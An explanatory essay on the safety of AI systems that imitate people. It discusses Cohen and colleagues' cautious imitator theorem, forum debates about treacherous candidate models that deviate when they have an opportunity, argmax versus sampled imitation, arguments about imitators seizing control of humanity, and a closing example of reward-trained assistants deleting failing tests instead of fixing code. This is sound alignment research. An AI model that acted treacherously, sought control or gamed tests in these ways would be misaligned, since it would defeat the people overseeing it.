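Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption because, for example, a sales rep who upsets a client can't start the relationship again. Their imitator never finishes training, but it asks the demonstrator for help less and less often.

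### How the imitator picks an action

The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, each with a prior weight $w(\pi)$. As it sees her act, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\pi\mid h_t)\;\propto\;w(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\ \text{demonstrator acted}}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$$

The product covers only the steps at which she chose the action, so the imitator doesn't treat its own behaviour as evidence about her.

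Next it decides which policies to take seriously. It ranks them by weight and keeps the $n$th policy if

$$w(\pi_n\mid h_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h_t)$$

where the engineers choose $\alpha$. Suppose four policies have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. With $\alpha=0.05$ the imitator keeps the first three, because 8% is more than a twentieth of 98% but 2% is less than a twentieth of 100%. With $\alpha=0.01$ it keeps all four, and with $\alpha=0.1$ only the top two. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious.

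The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible policy, and asks the demonstrator with the probability $\theta$ that is left over:

$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h_t)=\min_{\pi\ \text{plausible}}\pi(a\mid h_t),\qquad \theta(h_t)=1-\sum_a\pi^{i}(a\mid h_t)$$

The table shows this calculation for three actions and two plausible policies, X and Y. The last two rows also include the actions the demonstrator chooses when the imitator asks her.

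| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Policy Y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Overall result if X is her true policy | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 | |
| Overall result if Y is her true policy | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 | |

The imitator never takes an action without asking her more often than she would take it, whichever policy is hers. When the imitator does ask, she may also choose that action, so the action's overall probability can exceed its probability under her policy, but by no more than a factor of $1+\theta$, which is 1.2 here.

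Her answers also help the imitator learn. If X is her true policy and X and Y start with equal weight, Y's weight falls below 1% after about 50 answers on average, or about 250 decisions. With $\alpha=0.01$ the imitator then discards Y, stops asking and samples from X. If one plausible policy always takes action 1 and another always takes action 2, every minimum is zero and the imitator always asks.

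### The theorem on unlikely events

The proof requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the candidates, an assumption called realizability. It also requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than the true policy's prior weight $w$. Finally, the demonstrator and the rest of the world must respond to an action the same way whether she or the imitator chose it.

The imitator's caution protects against a harmful act only while the true policy is in the plausible set. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that the true policy ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, that chance is at most 0.1%.

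They also prove a limit on how often the imitator asks. With $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\theta(h_t)^3\Big]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Because the limit applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, the imitator might never stop asking completely. If it asked with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps, and would still be asking about once every 1,000 steps at the end of them.

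The main theorem concerns any event $B$ in the first $t$ steps that has probability $p$ when the demonstrator acts throughout. When the imitator acts instead, the probability that $B$ happens and the true policy never leaves the plausible set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,p}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

The proof starts from the fact that each step can multiply the event's probability by at most $1+\theta$, where $\theta$ shrinks as the imitator learns. The bound falls to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly, because it depends on the cube of a logarithm. For extremely small $p$, squaring $p$ divides the bound by only about eight.

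The guarantee is much stronger for actions the demonstrator would never take. If the true policy gives an action zero probability, the minimum is zero too, so the imitator can't take it while that policy is in the set.

Cohen and colleagues focus on unlikely events because people already keep the most devastating outcomes very rare. They argue that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. Earlier guarantees did not account for this because they assumed a maximum possible loss.

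### A travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, her probability of saying yes to a given feature is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 candidate policies. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop following the usual pattern.

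The simulation consisted of 20 runs with $\alpha=10^{-14}$, each with 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 would have involved a request. The imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, or for 4% of the requests, and no client ever left.

The theorem's figures are far more pessimistic than this. If all the candidates start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$. The limit on asking then has no effect, since 32,768 cubed probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768 anyway. The bound on bad events drops below 100% only when

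$$p<e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}$$

which in this example is about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. So the theorem proves that a limit exists, but it doesn't give a number that anyone could use to certify a real system. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

The factor of $1+\theta$ is more useful once the imitator has learned a lot. If the chances of asking over a stretch of decisions never add up to more than 0.1, any event in that stretch is at most about 10.5% more likely than under the demonstrator, provided her true policy is still in the set.

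### Objections and replies

michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented the result on a forum for AI safety researchers, who debated it at length. (This is the forum name of Michael Cohen, the paper's first author.) Inner alignment is the problem that training may select a model with aims of its own, which behaves well until it has a good opportunity to act on them. The cautious rule is a defence against this, because a treacherous candidate can't make the imitator do anything that another plausible candidate rules out.

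One objection is that no computer model will match a person exactly, so the true policy won't be among the candidates. The forum post replies that imitation at least avoids a common obstacle, since an imitator can be bigger than the person it models, whereas no system can be bigger than a world that contains it. The paper concedes that assuming the true policy is among the candidates is unrealistic in many settings. It describes as plausible, but doesn't prove, that the imitator would still be safe if the closest candidate rarely caused bad events.

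Paul Christiano's main objection was that the imitator might have to ask the demonstrator far too often. Suppose 999 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, and each predicts the demonstrator perfectly except for one catastrophic mistake, made at a different time from the others. Each mistake forces the imitator to ask, and each answer eliminates only one candidate, so the imitator asks 999 times. If each answer had eliminated half the candidates, ten would have been enough. The paper mentions a similar worst case and suggests having the demonstrator act alone at first, which helps if most wrong candidates soon make mistakes.

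Cohen replied that the example was unrealistic as a starting point, because most wrong candidates would err early and often. In his view, the number of questions eventually depends on the treacherous candidates' weight relative to the honest one's. He expected this ratio to be manageable, since a treacherous candidate has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate, which should make it more complicated.

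Christiano wasn't convinced, because a part isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a longer one. Under the usual prior, each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight. He wouldn't be surprised if the honest model needed 100 more bits than a treacherous one when the models are a trillion bits long. The treacherous models would then outweigh the honest one by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$.

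Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a different rule for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation and has two options. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she assumed that the treacherous candidates have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and the true one has at least $\delta$. The imitator acts only if one option leads by more than $\varepsilon$, or if no remaining candidate supports the other. It then needs roughly

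$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac\varepsilon\delta$$

questions. With $\varepsilon=10\%$ and $\delta=0.1\%$, this is just over 100. Christiano agreed that it answered his question for demonstrators of this kind, but he thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more. Neither side had a way to measure the ratio, so this part of the dispute remained a matter of judgement.

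### No practical version yet

The forum debate also covered how to build such an imitator. Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, pointed out that training a neural network normally produces one model, not a ranked list of every plausible one. An obvious substitute is to train several networks separately and ask the demonstrator when the networks disagree. The paper cites Menda and colleagues (2019), who made an imitator more robust this way. But Hubinger argued that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake.

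Suppose each of five networks has a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all five miss it in one case out of 100,000. If they share a blind spot, all five miss it in one case out of ten, and because they agree, the imitator doesn't query the human. Kosoy suggested starting the networks from different random settings or adding noise to their training, though this helps only if the networks end up with different blind spots.

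In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues recommend the cautious imitator as the reference for the KL penalty. An agent that stays close to it stays at least as close to the trusted person, as long as her true policy is in the plausible set. But they say nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation. They are reluctant to endorse using a group of networks where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

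Their experiment with an ordinary language model illustrates the weakness they want to remove. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A KL limit of 10 over the whole conversation kept it close to Mixtral, an open language model. The agent learned to stay silent much of the time, because the student then often gave an empty reply, which earned a middling score.

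A KL limit of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations ($e^{10}$). The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. If so, Mixtral is more likely than people to behave this way, and the agent exploited the difference. A cautious imitator could avoid this if one of its plausible models gave such silence a realistic probability.

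### Why argmax has no such limit

Suppose a worker who sees a warning stops to ask her supervisor 30% of the time and carries on otherwise. If a job produces five warnings, she carries on past all of them 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). An argmax imitator always carries on past all five, because that is the more likely action at each warning. The table compares the rules for five warnings and for twenty.

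| Imitator | Ignores five warnings | Ignores twenty warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a perfect model | 17% | 0.08% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1/2 | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cautious, while still unsure | 27% | 0.5% |
| Argmax | 100% | 100% |

The cautious imitator in the third row has two plausible policies. Under the correct one the worker stops 30% of the time, and under the other she stops 20% of the time. The imitator carries on alone with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.2 and asks the worker with probability 0.1. When asked, she carries on 70% of the time, so the total probability of carrying on is 0.77 per warning. These figures are for an imitator that learns nothing from her answers. In practice it would learn which policy is right, and its figures would fall towards those in the first row.

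A bound like the one Cohen and colleagues prove must approach zero for events that are rare enough under the demonstrator. Argmax breaks any such bound. If carrying on has probability $c$ at each of $n$ warnings, with $0.5<c<1$, then

$$P_{\text{demonstrator}}(\text{ignores all }n)=c^n\to0,\qquad P_{\text{argmax}}(\text{ignores all }n)=1$$

As the number of warnings grows, the chance that the person ignores them all falls towards zero, while the argmax imitator is still certain to ignore them all. More data doesn't help, because argmax multiplies the probability of ignoring each warning by $1/c$ even with a perfect model. The cautious imitator's factor of $1+\theta$ shrinks towards 1 as it learns. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilizers, which are goal-seeking systems with a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can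 become than it is in human demonstrations.

Whole-sequence argmax might do better or worse in this example. If the job ends when the worker stops, the most probable complete trajectory is to stop at the first warning, which happens 30% of the time, so the imitator would always stop there. But if her conversation with the supervisor can go in two equally likely ways, stopping there splits into two trajectories with a probability of 15% each, and the most probable trajectory is to ignore all five warnings. Whether the imitator stops therefore depends on how finely the engineers describe a conversation, and a safety property shouldn't depend on that.

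### Harms that people commit

Sampling reproduces a demonstrator's harmful behaviour along with everything else. Suppose people commit some harmful act once in 100,000 decisions. Someone who makes 200 decisions a day would do it about once every 500 working days. A system that makes ten million decisions would do it 100 times on average.

The theorem gives no protection here. One person has about a 1% chance of committing the act over 1,000 decisions. Over ten million decisions, even people would almost certainly commit it at least once, so there is no unlikely event to bound. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, but people cause lesser harms often enough for a sampler to repeat them.

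The probability of a rare act is also hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that an act occurs less than once in 100,000 decisions, we would need about 300,000 recorded decisions in which it never occurs. A model trained on fewer could easily overestimate the act's probability, as language models do with very unlikely words. The cautious imitator uses the lowest plausible estimate, which helps with this error but not with harmful acts that people actually commit.

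An argmax imitator never commits an act that is rare in every situation. But an act that is rare overall can still be what most people do under pressure, such as hiding a serious mistake when their job is at risk. The table gives four ways people could commit a harmful act once in 100,000 decisions, assuming they either commit it or behave well.

| Where people commit the harmful act | Expected harms in ten million decisions, people or a sampler | Expected harms, argmax |
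|---|---|---|
| Equally often in every situation | 100 | 0 |
| In 40% of cases where a situation arises once in 40,000 decisions | 100 | 0 |
| In 60% of cases where a situation arises once in 60,000 decisions | 100 | 167 |
| In 90% of cases where a situation arises once in 90,000 decisions | 100 | 111 |

An engineer who knew only the overall rate of a harm couldn't tell whether argmax would remove it or make it more common. Someone who wanted to cause the harm could also exploit argmax, because pressure that works on 60% of people works on an argmax imitator every time.

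Milgram's obedience study is a real example of most people choosing a harmful action, since 65% of participants continued to the strongest shock. At each earlier level, at least 65% of those who reached it must have continued, so an imitator that always took the most likely action would give the strongest shock every time. An imitator that sampled from a perfect model of the participants would refuse at some point in 35% of runs, the same share as among the participants.

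The cautious imitator would also behave like the participants, because its standard of safety is the demonstrator. Engineers therefore need to choose demonstrators carefully. In their work on the KL penalty, Cohen and colleagues require only people who can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes that matter. That is realistic for some outcomes, but it is much harder to be sure that someone would avoid acts that people commit only under unusual pressure.

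### Many copies of one imitator

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same imitator, and their mistakes may coincide in a way that people's usually don't. Suppose 60% of people give in to a certain pressure. If 1,000 people face it separately, about 400 refuse, and some of them may raise the alarm. If 1,000 argmax copies face it, they all give in.

This matters most where safety relies on several people checking one another. If a fraud needs ten people, and each would agree to it with probability 0.6 independently of the others, all ten agree only 0.6% of the time, whereas ten argmax copies always agree. If the probability is 0.4, ten people all agree about once in 10,000 attempts, and argmax copies never do. So argmax sometimes makes a group safer, but it removes the variety that lets one member stop the others.

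Sampling preserves the variety only if the copies draw their actions independently. Ten copies that use the same random numbers in the same situation all act the same way, so they commit the fraud together 60% of the time. The same happens if 60% of people would always agree, 40% would always refuse, and every copy imitates the same randomly chosen person. A developer who wanted the protection of a mixed group would have to make different copies imitate different people.

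Independent draws don't protect against a flaw in the model itself, because every copy shares it. If an accountant misunderstands a new tax rule, her colleagues may catch the error, but if an imitator has learned the rule incorrectly, so have any copies that check its work.

Many copies of the cautious imitator could also stop at the same time. Suppose 10,000 are running when something unfamiliar happens, and each copy's chance of asking rises to 20%. About 2,000 questions then arrive together, perhaps for a handful of people to answer. One answer could update every copy, which would help if the questions were similar and could wait, but a copy driving a car on a motorway can't wait. Christiano raised this kind of simultaneous failure as an open problem. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking is always safe, but Kosoy said that this assumption should be questioned.

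## Proposals to make advanced AI safe by imitating people

The cautious imitator has an exact rule for choosing its actions, while most other proposals for safe AI based on imitation describe what the system should learn but leave open how it should choose what to do. Their shared motive is that nobody knows how to write down everything people value, but a trustworthy person's conduct already reflects much of it. A system that acts as that person would might therefore be safe without anyone specifying those values.

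### Answering questions as a trusted person would

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "robust human imitation" among eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They start with a system that asks a human operator for advice when its training leaves the right action unclear, and then make that advice the system's whole objective. The system tries to do what a trusted person would do after some time to think. They argue that, if this works, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities.

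In their test case, a system receives questions in ordinary language and a large record of one person's answers to earlier questions. It should give the sort of answer she would give, and they want a statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become reliably good. One option is to train it against a judge, as in Christiano's mimicry game, but a judge that understands grammar but not content would only teach it to write grammatical answers. They don't say whether the system should sample its answers or give the likeliest one.

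The choice between argmax and sampling affects which guarantees are possible. Taylor and colleagues want some very strong guarantees, such as that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. A sampler would eventually repeat the person's rare serious mistakes, while argmax makes none if a serious mistake is never her most likely answer. Giving her more time to think reduces the difference between the two. If she gets a question right 70% of the time at first and 99% of the time after an hour's checking, the sampler's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, while argmax is right in both cases.

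An argmax imitator may also be easier to build than a sampler. Taylor and colleagues worry that imitating an engineer designing a new type of jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of her, which could be harder to learn than engineering. An argmax imitator only has to predict which design she would choose most often, whereas a sampler has to predict how often she would choose each one.

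Argmax can misrepresent a person when answers are long, because a common response may be split among many wordings. Suppose the person objects to a risky plan 80% of the time, in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings, and otherwise writes "Fine". Each objection has a probability of 0.08% and "Fine" has 20%, so whole-sequence argmax approves the plan every time. Stepwise argmax objects if all the objections begin with the same word. But if their first words are spread evenly over ten possibilities, each has a probability of 8%, and stepwise argmax also writes "Fine". Engineers could avoid this by having the model decide whether to object before it writes anything else. Argmax would then always object, while a sampler would still object 80% of the time.

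### A frozen policy that still acts at random

Michael Cohen's forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes an AI that imitates a household of people at a computer. The AI picks the most likely policy, not the most likely action. Cohen explains in the comments that it would then take each action with roughly the probability that the people would, which is sampled imitation.

He also describes a version that never freezes. It keeps all the candidate policies, samples from their weighted average, and hands over to the people whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from their next action. A commenter pointed out that separate draws from this average could contradict each other, since one answer might come from a policy that assumes good weather and the next from a policy that assumes bad weather.

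Cohen replied that the imitator could sample a run of actions together, which amounts to picking one policy and keeping it until the people next intervene. Drawing the person first fixed the muddled survey respondents in the same way. Cohen had no complete answer to inconsistencies that can still appear after the people intervene. When there are several households, the operators label each one's data and use the label to choose which household to imitate, so the imitator doesn't blend them.

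The rule for handing over also limits how wrong the imitator's probabilities can be. If it expects to learn less than $\varepsilon$ from the next action, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\bar\pi)<\frac{\varepsilon}{w(\pi^*)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the people's true policy, $\bar\pi$ is the weighted average and $w(\pi^*)$ is the weight the imitator currently gives the true policy. This is useful for a sampler, because similar probabilities produce similar behaviour. It is much less useful for argmax. Suppose people raise an alarm 51% of the time and the imitator puts this at 49%. The divergence is only 0.0008, and a sampler would behave almost exactly as the people do. But the error takes an argmax imitator from always raising the alarm to never raising it.

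The many copies in Cohen's plan would do tasks such as monitoring computers and people. If a person notices a certain warning sign 40% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five independently sampled copies notices it. Argmax copies would all miss it, because missing it is the more likely behaviour.

### Consulting the same imitator a thousand times

Hubinger (2020) describes imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A person answers questions with the help of a model, and engineers train the model to imitate the answers the two produce together. The improved model then helps the person give better answers, which become the next training target. With unlimited data, computation and model size, the model would answer like an enormous tree of people who can each consult further people.

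Hubinger argues that the safety of this tree depends heavily on who the people are and how they behave. Its usefulness depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. His description leaves out how the model picks its answers, though a single question may require a great many answers.

Suppose the person at the top asks ten sub-questions, each helper asks ten more, and this continues for three levels. That makes 1,111 answers, including the one at the top. Suppose also that the chance of a mistake is the same for every question. The table gives the expected number of wrong answers, assuming samples are independent. The middle column shows the result of sampling five answers to each question and keeping the majority answer.

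| Share of people who make the mistake | Sampling | Sampling with a vote of five | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 40% | 444 | 353 | 0 |
| 60% | 667 | 758 | 1,111 |

Sampling works badly if the final answer depends on all the others. Even with a 1% error rate, the chance that all 1,111 answers are right is about 1 in 71,000. Argmax removes this problem, but it repeats any mistake that most people make, so asking again doesn't help. Under sampling, some of the helpers disagree, so the person who combines their answers can see that something is wrong.

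Voting makes the sampler more like argmax. With enough votes, the tree always gives the most popular answer, even when that answer is wrong. A tree that uses repeated voting to be reliable could therefore have argmax's weakness, even though each answer is sampled. Errors that the model has learned, or that everyone makes, recur with both sampling and argmax.

The choice rule can also change what the model learns. Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for the person in some of the training rounds. Suppose she answers A 60% of the time, and the model supplies half of the answers it trains on. The model's probability of A, $q$, then settles where

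$$q=\tfrac12(0.6)+\tfrac12f(q)$$

Here $f(q)$ is how often the model answers A after applying its choice rule. If the model samples, $q$ stays at 60%. It settles at 75% at a temperature of 1/2, and at 80% under argmax. Switching to sampling after training wouldn't restore the person's percentages, because the model would have learned the wrong ones.

### Why a good imitator should not cause extinction

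Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation is safe in the most important respect, because an advanced imitator of people is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and if someone did, very few people in that position would accept extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well.

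They add that training pushes the imitator towards "indistinguishability from humans", which they consider a fundamentally safe target. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to explain carefully how such training would go wrong. They reply to six such explanations, most of which involve part of the imitator taking control of the imitator's behaviour for that part's own ends. They never say whether the imitator samples an action or takes the most likely one. They describe a network that gives probabilities for actions and later predicts what people would do, which fits either rule.

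The argument that imitating people makes AI safe works well for a sampler with an accurate model, because whole runs of its behaviour are as likely as they would be for people. An argmax imitator is easy to tell from a person, since it never takes a break and plays the same chess game repeatedly. That doesn't make it dangerous, but whether an imitator behaves like a person and whether it is safe need separate checks.

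The claim that nobody has ever gained total control is about whole histories, and argmax can change the probability of a whole history, as it did with the ignored warnings. Suppose that taking control requires 50 steps, and that a person who reaches any step takes it with probability 0.6. If ten billion people started, the chance that any of them would finish is only about 8%. An argmax imitator would take all 50 steps, and one that sampled at a temperature of 0.1 would finish 42% of the time.

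So the fact that nobody has ever ruled the world doesn't show that an argmax imitator wouldn't. The example is extreme, because it assumes that most people would continue at each of the 50 steps and that nobody would stop them. If most people would turn back at even one step, an argmax imitator would always turn back there. People who have sought total power have also met resistance, which argmax does nothing to weaken. An argmax imitator may well be safe here, but the evidence has to come from what most people do at each step, which is much harder to find out than whether anyone has ruled the world.

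The claim that few people would accept extinction is more defensible, because it can apply to a single decision. If one person in 100 would accept it, a sampler would accept it 1% of the time and argmax never would. But nobody has had to make this decision, so under either rule the model has to extrapolate from quite different situations.

An argmax imitator might still allow extinction without choosing it. Preventing a slow disaster might depend on something people do only occasionally, such as checking an instrument, and the imitator would leave that out just as it leaves out breaks.

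The point about training holds only in part. Training makes the model's probabilities more like people's, but engineers apply the choice rule afterwards, and ordinary behavioural cloning doesn't score the runs that argmax produces. Better training therefore doesn't make those runs more human. However, Cohen and Hutter's replies about what might form inside the network during training apply equally to both rules.

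They suggest that regulators could safely treat imitators differently from AI systems that plan over the long term. Regulators would then need to decide whether an argmax imitator counts as an imitator, since it learns from people but doesn't reproduce how they behave over time.

### When the imitator learns to plan

People plan, so a system that imitates them well will probably learn to plan too. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) worried that it might learn a slightly wrong version of human planning. For example, a person might look only a limited distance ahead or want only a limited amount of something, while the imitator learns to plan without such limits. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters and acknowledged that such errors might be fairly harmless.

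Cohen replied in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* that the data would quickly rule out a dangerously powerful planner, because the people recorded in it don't try to take over the world. Krueger thought this was a very good argument, but he was thinking of neural networks, which might discover planning in one sudden step, learn people's limits only later, and could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter respond to a similar worry by arguing that if a small change to the model would explain the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

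Whether an imitator uses argmax or sampling matters if some doubt remains about which model of human behaviour is correct. Suppose it gives 5% of the weight to an unlimited planner and 95% to an accurate model of people. If people usually do the same thing in this situation, argmax does it too, whereas a sampler follows the planner 5% of the time. But if people choose evenly among 100 reasonable actions, and the planner always picks one that none of them would, each human action has a probability of 0.95% and the planner's has 5%, so argmax follows the planner every time.

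Whole-sequence argmax is even more vulnerable, for the same reason that the empty translation became the mode. If people choose between two equally likely actions at each of 40 steps, a planner that always follows the same plan needs only about a trillionth of the weight for its plan to be the most probable sequence.

Cohen's frozen imitator avoids this problem because it compares policies before it picks any action. The accurate model has 95% of the weight, so the imitator selects it however varied people's actions are. The imitator then samples actions from that model and never follows the planner.

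Argmax can also make an imitator a better planner than the people it learned from, as with Maia 1100 in chess. But it wouldn't remove the limits Krueger has in mind. If nearly everyone looks only a few moves ahead, the most likely move is also one chosen by looking only a few moves ahead.

### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what a person will write is harder than writing it. Suppose someone posts a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factorise it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. So training continues to reward improvement even after a model is as intelligent as the people who wrote the text.

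Yudkowsky compares a model that imitates people to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which errors he will make, and makes them when she plays him. She can play his errors correctly without being as error-prone as he is. If she samples from what he might do, she makes each error as often as he does, and her performance shows no sign of greater ability. If she always does what he is most likely to do, she leaves out his occasional errors but keeps the ones he usually makes.

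Whether a model samples or takes the argmax doesn't change how hard its training task is, because training scores the model's probabilities before it chooses an output. But it does affect whether the trained model is a simulator, by one definition. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes an essay by a writer known as janus, who calls such models simulators because repeated sampling produces runs that follow the distribution they have learned. Repeated argmax doesn't produce runs that follow this distribution.

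Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, accepts that predicting a person is harder than imitating her and looks for a way around this. A program that behaves exactly like a particular person, including her randomness, produces a realistic action each time it runs. To find the probability of that action, we might have to run the program many times and count how often the action occurs. Estimating a probability of 1% with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 runs. Because prediction requires this extra work, training a model to predict the person might produce something more capable than she is, with a way of thinking unlike hers.

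If the person were deterministic, she would do the same thing every time, so one run would be enough, and sampling and prediction would be equally difficult. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the imitator detailed recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make her next action much easier to predict. With very recent recordings, the imitator could check what she had already decided, so the engineers would give it older and older recordings as training went on. The aim is an emulation, a digital copy of one person that keeps behaving like her in new situations.

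Argmax and sampled imitation of a deterministic person would produce the same behaviour, because her most likely action would have probability 1. Real people can look random to an observer even if their brains are deterministic. For example, someone who chooses tea on 60% of mornings may be entirely predictable to anyone who can read her brain activity.

Sampling and argmax would diverge again as the recordings got older. Suppose fresh recordings predict the person's choices with 99.9% confidence, and hour-old ones with 80%. Over 1,000 choices, a sampler would depart from argmax about once with fresh recordings and 200 times with old ones. Once the emulation was running on its own, there would presumably be no new recordings of the original person facing the same choices. Its designers would then have to choose between sampling and argmax, and Wyeth doesn't say in the post which they should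 use.

Wyeth is also less confident than Cohen and Hutter that ordinary imitation learning is safe, and suspects that large neural networks trained this way would not be safe by default. The plan adds precautions such as training the imitator from scratch, so that it doesn't start out much smarter than the person. It also requires a carefully controlled environment, so that the imitator has to predict only the person and not the world around her.

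### Assistants after reward training

These arguments apply to systems that only imitate, which include the base models behind the leading AI assistants but not the finished assistants. In their 2025 paper on the KL penalty, Cohen and colleagues describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. "All" may be too strong, given the Mistral model in Jang and colleagues' tests, but the description fits the leading assistants.

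Even the base model may not imitate only people. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the question of what a pure predictor of human text could do no longer matters in practice, because models now learn from so much synthetic data and human feedback.

Sampling from an assistant like this doesn't reproduce human frequencies, because reward training has changed the probabilities. Suppose programmers faced with a failing test delete it one time in 1,000 instead of fixing the code, and the base model has learned this frequency exactly. If deleting the test earns more reward, training multiplies the odds of deletion by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

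| Extra reward divided by penalty weight | Sampling deletes the test | Argmax deletes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | Never |
| 4 | 5% | Never |
| 6 | 29% | Never |
| 7 | 52% | Always |

A developer who tested only with argmax would see nothing wrong until deleting tests had become more common than the alternative. Sampling would reveal the habit much earlier, but the sampled imitator would also delete some tests.

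Cohen and Hutter don't claim that their argument covers assistants whose training rewards them for something other than imitating people. They say the risk from imitators stands "in stark contrast" to the risk from reinforcement learning agents and similar systems that plan over the long term. The fact that people have never done something tells us little about whether an assistant trained with such rewards will do it.
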